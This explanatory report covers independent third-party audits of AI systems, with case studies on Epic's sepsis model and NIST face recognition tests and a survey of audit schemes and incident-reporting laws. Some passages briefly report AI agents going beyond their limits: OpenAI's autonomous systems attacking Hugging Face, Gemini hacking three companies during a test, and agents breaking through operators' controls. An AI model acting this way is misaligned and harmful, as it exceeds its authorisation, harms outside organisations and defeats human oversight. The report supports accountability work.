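# Independent Third-Party Audits of AI Systems: Who Audits, What They Can See, and What Follows

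## What a third-party audit of an AI system is

A third-party audit of an AI system is an examination of the system by people who did not build, buy or run it. The system may be a program that ranks job applicants, a tool that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, or a large general-purpose model behind a product such as ChatGPT. Journalists, university researchers, civil rights groups, consulting firms and government agencies have all done this work. They use different methods and disagree about which of them should be called auditors.

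Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *Frontier AI Auditing* for using outside auditors. Developers do not fully understand the risks of what they build, and the people who judge whether a system is safe enough work for a company that wants to release it. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have a stake in the conclusion, but the second reason holds regardless of who gives it.

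### Audits, evaluations and impact assessments

An auditor compares what a system does with what someone has said it should do. This is the core of the definition in *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a study of how audits work in AI and in older industries. That expectation can come from a law, a technical standard or the company's own advertising. The auditor then reports a finding to the company, the public, a regulator or a court.

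In the AI field, "evaluation" usually means testing a model by giving it a set of tasks and scoring its answers. Brundage and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any measurement of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. They reserve "verification" for checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's statement of how much computing power it used in training. An audit can include both evaluation and verification.

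If a company reports that its chatbot refused 98 per cent of dangerous requests, that is an evaluation result. An auditor would ask what refusal rate the company's safety policy requires, whether the tested version is the one people use, and whether the company ran other tests that it left out.

An impact assessment is a forecast of a system's effects. It is usually more open-ended than an audit, with room for trade-offs that no measurable standard covers, and the organisation that builds or uses the system normally writes it. Audits and impact assessments can overlap. Raji and colleagues' examples of third-party audits include the human rights impact assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar, which Facebook engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to carry out in 2018.

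### First, second and third parties

Take a program that scores job applicants from recorded video interviews. A software vendor develops it and a supermarket chain deploys it.

In a first-party audit, the vendor's own staff check the system. They can see all of it and are well placed to get faults fixed. Amazon dropped a hiring algorithm after its own reviewers found that it discriminated against women, a case that became public in 2018. Outsiders rarely learn what such audits find or whether the company acted on the findings.

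If the supermarket checks the program, or hires a firm to check it, that is a second-party audit. It usually tests whether the vendor has kept to the contract. For example, if the vendor promised that the scores would be as accurate for applicants with a foreign accent as for everyone else, the supermarket might test that before paying. The applicants are not parties to the contract, and it may not cover their concerns.

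A third-party auditor is someone other than the vendor, the supermarket or anyone acting for the supermarket. It could be a consulting firm that the vendor invites in, which may get to read the code but depends on the vendor's cooperation. It could also be a reporter who records the same answers in two accents, submits both and compares the scores. The reporter doesn't need anyone's cooperation but sees only the scores, and only if the program shows them to applicants.

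### Commissioned and uncontracted auditors

People disagree about whether the consultant and the reporter both count as third parties. By the convention Raji and colleagues describe, a third-party auditor is an ostensibly independent party engaged specifically to do the audit, usually against standards fixed beforehand. The consultant fits this definition, but the reporter does not. Raji and colleagues note that the work of journalists, academics and non-profits is not conventionally called auditing, however much it has exposed. They separately distinguish internal oversight, by anyone with an employment or contractual tie to the audited company, from external oversight, by people with no such tie. A hired consultant can therefore be a third party and still fall outside external oversight.

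*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) defines the term differently. It classes audits by contractors as second-party and requires a third-party auditor to have no contractual relationship with the target. Under this definition, a reporter is a typical third-party auditor, and a consultant hired by the target no longer counts as one. Raji co-wrote both papers, which came out in the same year, so the disagreement reflects unsettled terminology more than a division between two camps.

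The definition of "third-party" affects what a company can advertise. Pymetrics, which sells candidate screening, paid university researchers to examine its code and test the system on deliberately biased data. Several pymetrics employees co-authored the resulting paper. When the company marketed the work as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit", many members of the research community that had published the paper objected in an open letter. Researchers also disagree about how to classify audit laws. Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe New York City's 2021 rule on hiring software as a mandate for third-party audits, while Raji and colleagues list it among policies that rely on internal ones.

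Writers on the most advanced models mostly follow the older convention. Brundage and colleagues reserve "frontier AI auditing" for third-party work with deep access to non-public information, which usually requires an agreement with the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, worked under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information from the published text.

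Third-party auditors can be either commissioned, meaning they work under a contract with the audited company, or uncontracted. The distinction is based on the contract rather than payment because a contract can determine what an auditor sees and may publish, even when the auditor works for free. Some organisations do both kinds of work, so the terms describe their role in a particular audit. Regulators are also uncontracted auditors, but they may have legal power to demand a company's files, while journalists have to work with what the public can access.

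### What there is to audit, and when

An AI system passes through several stages, and each produces different material for an auditor to examine. The table shows these stages for the interview program.

| Stage | What an auditor can examine | In the case of the interview program |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Documents on purpose, intended users and known risks | How the vendor defined a good employee |
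| Training | Data, labels and training records | Whose past interviews the model learned from |
| Testing | The model, the company's own tests and their results | Error rates by accent, sex or race |
| Internal use | Logs, monitoring, security and staff accounts | How the vendor used the program on its own applicants before selling it |
| Release | The finished system, its instructions and the decision to release | What the vendor told employers about its limits |
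| Use after release | Outcomes, complaints and later updates | Who got a job offer and who did not |

The model is only one part of an AI system, but it gets most of the attention. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) cite a count in which more than 57 per cent of the measures proposed for responsible AI target the model and 3 per cent target the full system. They screened 4,259 documents for audits that look at how the parts of an AI system work together, and kept 58. Some of these documents still treated a model's score as the system's score. For example, an audit of skin-cancer classifiers measured only model-level figures such as sensitivity, the share of true cases a model catches. A clinic's results also depend on which patients it photographs and what the doctor does with the model's answer. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 documents proposed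 an audit method rather than applying an existing one. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", and most of those left out who the auditor was or what qualified them.

Internal use is a minor stage for a hiring tool, but it may be the most important one for frontier AI companies, which use new models for their own research and coding before the public sees them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument against the older practice of testing only the final version shortly before release. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, points to an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Apollo had a stake in the argument because it was preparing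 to become an evaluator with inside access, but METR had already moved in this direction. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risks from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

An audit may examine the company as well as its models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover a developer's information security and how it makes safety decisions, because a sound test of one component can still give the wrong idea of the whole. They also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes the model or the software around it.

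### Five features of an audit system

Older industries have had to decide how auditors are selected, given access and paid. Raji and colleagues compare US audit schemes in finance, health, environmental protection and other fields on five design features.

- Target and scope: who faces an audit, what sets it off, and what the auditor checks. Nursing homes in the Medicare and Medicaid programmes face a health inspection every year, and more often after complaints. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) audits clinical trials as a routine and also when someone reports an investigator.
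- Independence: who chooses and pays the auditor, and how long the two sides may stay together. Companies subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law on financial reporting, hire their own auditors, but the lead partner on the audit has to rotate.
- Access and protections: what the auditor may see, and what shields the auditor from retaliation. Nursing home inspectors can enter the building. Financial auditors can read the records.
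- Professional standards: what methods the auditor has to follow and who certifies the auditor. In California, only verifiers with accreditation from the state's Air Resources Board can do the yearly check on greenhouse gas reports.
- Action after the audit: who learns the result and who has to respond. The board that inspects American financial audit firms withholds some of its criticisms from the public if the firm fixes the defects within twelve months.

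Every scheme in the comparison gives the auditor some way to get confidential information, but outside auditors of AI have often had no such access. In the schemes where the audited company selects and pays its own auditor, some body accredits the auditors. AI had no settled equivalent of that body when Raji and colleagues wrote, and Brundage and colleagues were still proposing one in January 2026.

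Raji and colleagues conclude that a third-party audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit" if the company picks and pays the auditor and sets the scope and access, and little has to happen afterwards. They are more cautious about how these features combine. Their survey is selective and mostly American, and it examines each feature separately, although access may be of little use unless the auditor is also independent.

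### From newsroom audits to embedded evaluators

Social scientists had long run audit studies of discrimination, and American civil rights agencies had spent decades testing for unequal outcomes, before the newsroom ProPublica applied the idea to software in 2016. Its reporters analysed a score, sold by the company Northpointe, that predicted whether a defendant would offend again. They found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as future offenders more often than white ones. *Gender Shades*, an academic audit of commercial face-analysis products, followed in 2018. Both audits were uncontracted, and they brought the subject to public attention.

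Vendors then began to commission audits. HireVue, which sells interview software, hired the consulting firm ORCAA and drew criticism for misrepresenting the results and for requiring readers to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could see the report. By 2022, Costanza-Chock and colleagues had identified 438 people and 189 organisations in or around the field. Of the 152 people who answered their survey, 56 had taken part in an audit, and only 11 described themselves as third-party auditors in the strict sense of having no contract with the company they audit. The sample may not represent the field, but it suggests that the public debate relied on the work of few people.

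With general-purpose models, auditors began working more closely with developers. Starting with GPT-4, released in 2023, OpenAI gave outside teams early versions of its models to test before release. The GPT-5 tests covered risks including deception, offensive hacking and the planning of laboratory work. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, leading companies promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic began giving a METR team this access in October (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026), and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations in November. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said OpenAI's version fell well short of the promise.

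## What outside auditors find that developers, buyers and deployers miss

Developers, buyers and deployers each test an AI system for their own purposes, and tend to notice the faults that interfere with those purposes. The buyer and the deployer are often the same organisation. For example, a supermarket chain decides whether to buy a program that scores job interviews, and later employs the people it hired using the program. Outside auditors can help when a fault harms none of these companies, or when one of them knows about the fault and would rather not disclose it.

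### What each insider sees

Developers measure whether a system does what they built it to do. If the vendor of the interview program wants to predict which applicants will stay for a year, its engineers will check how well the scores predict that, but they may never check what happens to an applicant with a stammer. Raji and colleagues add that internal auditors sometimes concentrate on problems that are easier to measure and fix. Critics made this complaint about Twitter, Facebook and HireVue, saying that the companies' work on fairness drew attention away from privacy, misinformation and whether the product worked at all.

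Bad news about an AI system also hurts its developer. Google dismissed researchers on its own AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later turned out to be essential to the company's plans. Facebook reportedly suppressed warnings from its researchers about bias and misinformation campaigns. Raji and colleagues cite both cases as conflicts of interest. Insiders at both companies had found problems but were not free to report them to the public.

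A buyer usually starts from the vendor's figures. To check them, it needs a record of real outcomes, staff who can analyse that record, and enough detail about the vendor's test to know whether its own results are comparable with the vendor's. Many buyers don't try to check. For example, hospitals commonly adopt sepsis-prediction software without validating it themselves, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

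The deployer sees real outcomes, but only for the people it hires. Suppose the supermarket runs 1,000 applicants through the interview program and hires the 100 with the highest scores. A year later, its managers can count how many of the 100 did badly, but they can't tell how the other 900 would have done. If the program marks down good applicants with foreign accents, the supermarket's own figures will still look fine.

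Those 900 applicants are not the vendor's customers. A supermarket that dislikes the program can complain to the vendor or cancel the contract, while a rejected applicant may not know that software produced the score. Raji and colleagues call people in this position "affected non-users". They give the example of police software, whose maker listens to police officers, although the residents whose safety is at stake may want something different from it. They also cite online hate speech, which companies and regulators often define differently from the people who experience it. Some moderation tools have censored the people they were meant to protect.

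An outside auditor can instead start from the affected people, for example by collecting results from rejected applicants. But outside auditors won't necessarily do this, and some of the best-documented outside findings concern the simpler question of whether the product works as well as its maker says.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals use records software from Epic Systems, which also offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

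Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked this against their own hospital's records in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), which covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. They identified sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 per cent. The model's AUC for predicting it was 0.63. At the alert setting they chose, the model flagged 18 per cent of all hospitalised patients but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. Only about 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

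Epic and the Michigan team measured different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and removed scores from after a clinician had intervened. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms, but objected that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

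Epic disputed the study in a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the set-up hypothetical and the alert threshold too low for ordinary doctors and nurses. It also pointed out that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, which is a real benefit. The threshold argument is weaker, because the AUC covers all possible thresholds. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but not the share of sepsis cases missed, which was 67 per cent.

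Later tests of the first version gave mixed but mostly discouraging results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports outside estimates of the AUC from 0.47 to 0.83, the highest of which matched Epic's best figure. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* attributes some of the spread to differences between hospitals. The model did worse where there was more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions. Another Michigan team found that the model did no better than chance when they used only data from before patients received treatment or tests (*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*). This supports the concern that the model was partly detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis.

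Epic released a second version in 2022 and adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that it had begun work on the new model in February 2021, four months before the 2021 study came out. If that's right, the study can't have prompted the rewrite, though it may have influenced the later work.

The new version held up much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, against Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same sites. So the outside test broadly confirmed the developer's headline number, and the researchers' additional findings were about what it would be like to use the model:

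- At a setting that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis.
- The score that marked this setting ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a threshold copied from one hospital could work badly in another.
- Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. At Michigan, this left out 30 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis.

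More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

These researchers worked at hospitals that used Epic's model, so they were independent of the developer but not of the deployer. Their position gave them patient records that a journalist would have struggled to get. A well-resourced buyer can do the same work before it commits. Before considering whether to use the second version of the model, Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, ran it on 198,494 encounters with the scores hidden from clinicians. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis was used. The choice of definition alone moved the AUC by 0.09, a large part of the gap in the original dispute.

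### NIST and face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit, so it is an outside auditor. Raji and colleagues use it as an example of one that failed. According to them, NIST did not measure demographic differences in its regular tests before 2019, and started only after the academic audit *Gender Shades*.

NIST published demographic results for face recognition before *Gender Shades* appeared in 2018. In its 2002 test, which used 121,589 images of 37,437 people, NIST found that the algorithms recognised men more easily than women, and older people more easily than younger ones. A follow-up, Grother's *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Supplemental Report* (2004), included results for an ethnic subpopulation. From 2017, NIST published demographic results roughly every month for one-to-one matching, in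 which an algorithm decides whether two photographs show the same person.

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) describe *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* as the first report to cover demographic differences in one-to-many searches, in which an algorithm looks for a face in a whole database. They name a Georgetown University report on face recognition in policing, among other studies, as part of the motivation. Outsiders seem to have pushed NIST to widen work it had already begun, which is a smaller achievement than they are usually credited with.

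The 2019 tests covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers and 18.27 million images, including police mugshots, visa photographs and pictures from border crossings. Rates of false positives, where an algorithm wrongly matches two different people, varied most between groups, often by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With good-quality photographs from immigration applications, these rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Rates of false negatives, where an algorithm fails to match two pictures of the same person, usually varied by a factor of less than three.

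Developers had more reason to care about the smaller difference. A false negative locks a customer out of a phone, and the customer notices. In a search for visa fraud, a false positive can lead to a false accusation, detention or deportation, and the person harmed is not the vendor's customer. NIST had been giving developers of one-to-one algorithms their results by demographic group since 2017, hoping they would fix the differences. Grother and colleagues concede that a prime incentive for developers in these tests was to lower false negatives overall. The developers had the information but lacked a strong reason to act on it, so NIST planned to start reporting accuracy in a way that would push them towards equal false positive rates.

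The data developers have available also affects which errors they notice. Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, reversing the general pattern. Grother and colleagues suggest that a developer's location may be a rough guide to whose faces are in its training data. Engineers who test on similar photographs would have little chance of noticing high false positive rates on other groups.

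### What developers and outsiders publish about general-purpose models

The sepsis and face recognition cases each concern one kind of product. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison of what developers and outsiders publish about foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build products such as chatbots. They collected 186 reports that developers issued when releasing a model and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

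For each subject, a report scored 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for results without a clear method and 3 for enough detail to understand the results in context. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Third parties scored higher on all seven subjects in the statistical analysis, although the estimate for labour conditions is unreliable because almost nobody reported on them.

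Developers' reporting on the environment also fell over time. The average score was 2.25 for the four sampled models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025. Companies had shown that they could report these impacts, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop. Reuel and colleagues also describe a decline in reporting on bias, but those quarterly averages fluctuated and recovered somewhat at the end.

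The study's ten interviews with people at model developers help to explain the pattern. One person said that evaluations tended to happen if they helped product adoption, affected business metrics or were legally required. The same person said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company played it down in the current political climate. Another said companies avoided environmental reporting because they didn't want to look bad. By contrast, sensitive content such as hate speech got the most consistent attention, which interviewees linked to companies' fear of embarrassment.

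The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 probably overstates the outsiders' advantage. Reuel and colleagues found many of the third-party papers by searching for evaluations of each subject, and kept only peer-reviewed ones from that search. A paper found by searching for bias evaluations will usually describe one in detail, while a developer's release report covers the whole model and gets a zero for every subject it leaves out. The scores also measure how fully people reported a test, not whether the test was good or found a fault. The study is strong evidence that readers who rely on developers' reports will learn little about social impacts, but much weaker evidence that outsiders are better at finding problems.

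Outside auditors also miss things. They concentrate on popular models, mostly American ones, followed by Chinese ones, and neglect the rest. Unless the developer discloses it, they can't establish how many people labelled the training data, in which countries those people worked, or how much computing power the developer used.

Reuel and colleagues excluded the reports that METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute write in cooperation with developers, because those reports deal with dangers such as biological weapons. In this kind of work, finding a flaw is a separate task from making it known. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (Stanford HAI, 2024) describes a 2024 workshop at which Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind gave examples of finding flaws. He had worked on attacks that make a model reveal personal information from its training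 data, and on attacks that steal part of a commercial language model. An ordinary test of whether a model answers questions well would not detect either weakness.

METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic is closer to the second. NPR reports that METR's account of Anthropic using AI to speed up model development significantly raised concern about how near companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own. The finding concerned the company's research rather than a defect in a model, and Anthropic's staff presumably knew how they were working. METR contributed an outside account, though Anthropic had the right to redact it.

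### The case for insiders

In most respects, insiders know more than outside auditors, including what data went into a model, which tests failed and what changed last week. Victoria Westerhoff, who led the Microsoft team that attacked the company's own AI systems to test them, argued at the same 2024 workshop that knowing a product well helps a tester understand the harm it could do. Amazon's own reviewers found the discrimination in its hiring algorithm. Some developers in NIST's 2019 tests had already produced one-to-many algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between groups, and one of them, Idemia, had publicly described how it did so.

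Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, wants more outside scrutiny, but she also assumes that outside evaluators miss things a company's staff can point out. She told NPR that evaluators need to interview employees because employees "tell you what you're missing", and she complained that OpenAI's new programme restricted those conversations.

Outsiders also misread what they can see, or other people misread their results. Many people cited *Gender Shades* and a related study as proof that face recognition was biased. Grother and colleagues objected that neither had tested face recognition. Both studies tested software that guesses a person's gender from one photograph, whereas recognition software compares two photographs and estimates whether they show the same person. The causes were also disputed. IBM, whose software had done badly, produced a better version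 and reported that skin type by itself had a minimal effect on the software's decisions. Both points correct what people inferred from the audit without overturning its error rates. Grother and colleagues accept the wider lesson that demographic group can make a sizeable difference to software that processes faces, and their own tests then found large differences in recognition too.

Testing with the wrong threshold is a subtler mistake that can hide a fault altogether. Most face recognition systems use one threshold for everybody, and count two photographs as a match if their similarity score reaches it. Grother and colleagues criticise academic studies that instead adjust the threshold for each group until all have the same false positive rate, and then compare false negatives. The groups may look alike in such a study, yet one could still suffer ten times as many false matches under the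 single threshold used in practice. An auditor who doesn't know how customers set up the system could easily make this mistake.

Published cases also unfairly make outside audits look better than internal ones. An outside audit that catches a company overstating its accuracy makes the news, but one that finds nothing wrong may never be published. When company staff find a fault and fix it before release, the public usually doesn't hear about it. The 2026 validation of Epic's second model is useful partly because it's an exception, a published outside test that mostly agreed with the developer.

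Measuring the advantage of outside auditors would require insiders and outsiders to test the same version of the same system separately, using a definition of failure both had accepted beforehand. People independent of both teams would then decide which findings were real and count the real faults only the outsiders found, those only the insiders found, and each team's false alarms. Researchers would need to choose the systems in advance and publish every result. Some outside teams should get the same files as the insiders and others only the public product, to separate the benefit of independence from the effect of having less access.

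Even this comparison would miss faults that neither team thought to look for, such as harm to the rejected applicants. The researchers would have to follow the affected people long enough to learn what happened to them, and count those results too. The second Epic validation comes closest to such a comparison, since the company and the hospitals used the same measure of accuracy. But Epic's figures came from three validation sites, while the hospitals' figures came from four health systems that had each first tuned the model on their own past patients.

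## How audit targets and questions are chosen

Outside auditors can only find faults in the systems they examine, and they mostly find faults related to the question they set out to answer. Someone chooses the system and the question before testing starts. This may be a legislature, a regulator, the audited company, the auditor or the people the system affects.

### Four ways to pick a target

Some schemes cover every member of a class. From 2028, for example, Illinois will require every large developer of frontier models to hire an independent auditor each year. This works well for a small class, and no company can avoid an audit by keeping quiet. Auditing every employer that uses hiring software is much harder.

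Regulators with too few inspectors to audit every system can select by risk, auditing systems that decide on medical care before those that recommend films. They can also select by complaint. The FDA, for example, collects reports of harm from drugs and devices and re-examines products that attract repeated complaints. In the schemes that Raji and colleagues compared, public inspections were more likely to start from a complaint or a rule of thumb about risk than to cover everyone, because agencies lacked the capacity.

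Journalists, academics and campaign groups choose their own targets, but they can only choose systems they know about, and organisations rarely disclose the algorithms they use. Raji and colleagues list some partial remedies. New York's police department has to publish which surveillance technologies it uses, federal agencies give notice when they create records of personal information, and a journalists' database called Algorithm Tips collects algorithms used in government. These all concern public bodies, so they wouldn't reveal a private company's system, such as a supermarket's interview program.

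### A national reporting system

In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), Deborah Raji proposed a national incident reporting system to decide which audits come first. An oversight board would certify the auditors, and a regulator would get them the data they need. The 2022 paper adds that people outside the company would file complaints about algorithmic systems, and the regulator would look for systems that come up repeatedly. It could then use a tender or a bounty for finding faults to invite outside auditors to examine those systems, and impose penalties based on the results. Raji suggested the Federal Trade Commission because it already runs a complaints database and has enforcement powers.

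*Who Audits the Auditors?* also recommends standardised reporting of harm and, separately, telling people when an algorithm is making decisions about them. Harm reporting depends heavily on people being told, since they can't report a system they don't know about.

### Are complaints a good guide?

The best evidence for using complaints to choose audit targets comes from American nursing homes. *Nursing home complaints and quality of care* (Stevenson, 2006) used five years of national data on complaints that officials had investigated. Homes with more complaints had more deficiencies and fewer nurses and nurse aides. A home's complaint record also predicted what inspectors would find at its next inspection.

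Complaints seem to be a better guide to where to look than to how serious the problems are. *Consumer complaints in nursing homes*, a later study, examined 369 complaints that inspectors had upheld. About 18 per cent of the resulting deficiencies came from complaints that officials had initially classed as an immediate danger to residents. In 71 per cent of those, inspectors found a potential for harm but no actual harm.

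A lack of complaints is harder to interpret. McKnight's, a trade publication, quotes researchers who warn that residents of a home without complaints may be satisfied or may not know how to complain. *Bias in smart city governance* (Kontokosta and Hong, 2021) compared residents' reports to a city hotline in Kansas City with the measured condition of 29,884 stretches of street. People in low-income and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report bad streets and nuisances, although their streets were worse. These residents gave priority to more serious problems, so the bias may be smaller for grave harms.

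Few cities have such measurements, and without them a quiet neighbourhood could have few problems or few people reporting them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, separate the two by using duplicate reports. The first report of a fallen tree establishes that the tree is there. Later reports of the same tree show how readily people in that area report things. If reports arrive at a constant average rate, the estimate is:

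reporting rate = later reports ÷ total time between the first report and the end of the count

The average delay before a first report is one divided by this rate. Suppose two districts each have 500 days of such time across all their fallen trees. One has 100 later reports and the other has 25. The rates are 0.2 and 0.05 a day, so the average delay is 5 days in the first district and 20 days in the second. In real data from New York and Chicago, some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as quickly as others. In New York, areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents reported faster.

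An agency can correct for such differences. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (2023) did so when estimating which parts of New York had flooded, and the corrected estimates disadvantaged non-white and poorer residents less. But the duplicate method needs several people to see the same problem, and a rejected job applicant is usually the only witness. The bias also doesn't always run in the same direction. Raji and colleagues note that early complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, if anything, came more often from minority neighbourhoods.

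The bigger difficulty for AI is probably that the people affected see so little. Relatives who visit a nursing home can see a bedsore, but an applicant can't tell from a rejection whether the program was fair. Pooling reports can help, because a pattern may be visible across many cases but not in one. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes a statistical test that an analyst can repeat as reports about a system arrive, to see whether one group suffers disproportionate harm. Its worked examples are somewhat stylised, so it is still unclear how well the test would work in practice.

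### AI incident reporting in 2026

Existing reporting duties apply mostly to developers, and most cover only the largest models. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes the main American and European rules for these models. The EU has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software.

| Rule | Who has to report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
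| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Varies with the incident | August 2026 in the Act as passed |

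No US federal law clearly requires incident reports. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, a White House task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and then began designing a process for it. In the same month, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance covering near-misses and AI agents that break through their operator's controls without being told to.

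The state laws set a high threshold for reporting. Most of their categories require death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly qualified. That includes OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which California officials said fell below the threshold. OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Lawyers disagree about whether EU law required the report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that it did, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. Fischer and Presta think the law is unclear even in the Hugging Face case.

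The public has learned of incidents through channels other than these rules. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, names independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that AI agents broke into, and voluntary disclosures by developers as the sources. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and Google told the public almost two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

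A report also doesn't automatically lead to an audit. EU law doesn't require an independent investigation after an incident, and GovAI wants one for serious incidents and near-misses. Outside auditors may not see the reports. New York's reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). There is a trade-off, because a candid account of what engineers knew could help a plaintiff or prosecutor, as Hoefer points out. GovAI suggests trying legal protection for companies that report early and frankly.

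Raji's proposal was broader, meant to collect complaints about ordinary harms as well as disasters. The three state laws would not cover a hiring program that marks down foreign accents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, make a related criticism of New York's law. They want reporting to extend to every company in the chain that deploys a model, because developers can't observe what happens to models that other people download and run. They add that there are no standards yet for what an AI incident report should contain.

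### Fixing the question

Once an audit has a target, someone has to decide what to ask about it. Raji and colleagues contrast "Is there bias?" with the question of whether an advertising platform violates the disparate treatment provisions of the Fair Housing Act, the US law against housing discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a trait such as race or religion. An auditor could place housing adverts and check whether the platform lets a landlord exclude people by race. If it does, a regulator or court knows which law applies and which practice has to stop.

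An auditor who asks only "Is there bias?" has to choose which groups to compare, which outcome to measure and how large a difference counts as bias. The company can dispute each choice, and a finding of "some bias" doesn't show what to change. Raji and colleagues see the same problem in company reports on climate change, which US regulators had asked for without specifying which measures to use. Some companies disclosed nothing, others used stock phrases, and others gave detailed emissions figures.

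But a precise question can also miss problems. A platform might pass the disparate treatment test and still show housing adverts mostly to white users, because its software predicts they will click. That would be a question of disparate impact, which the auditor would have to ask separately.

Companies can also benefit from narrow questions. Clearview AI, whose face recognition software relies on photographs taken from the internet, claimed that the software was 100 per cent accurate across all demographic groups under a method devised by the American Civil Liberties Union. Even if true, this had no bearing on whether the company was entitled to the photographs, which was the subject of legal action in California, Illinois and the EU. HireVue's audit covered the documents for just one of its assessments. The Illinois audits will check whether a developer followed its own published safety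 procedures, so a developer with weak procedures could pass even if its model was unsafe.

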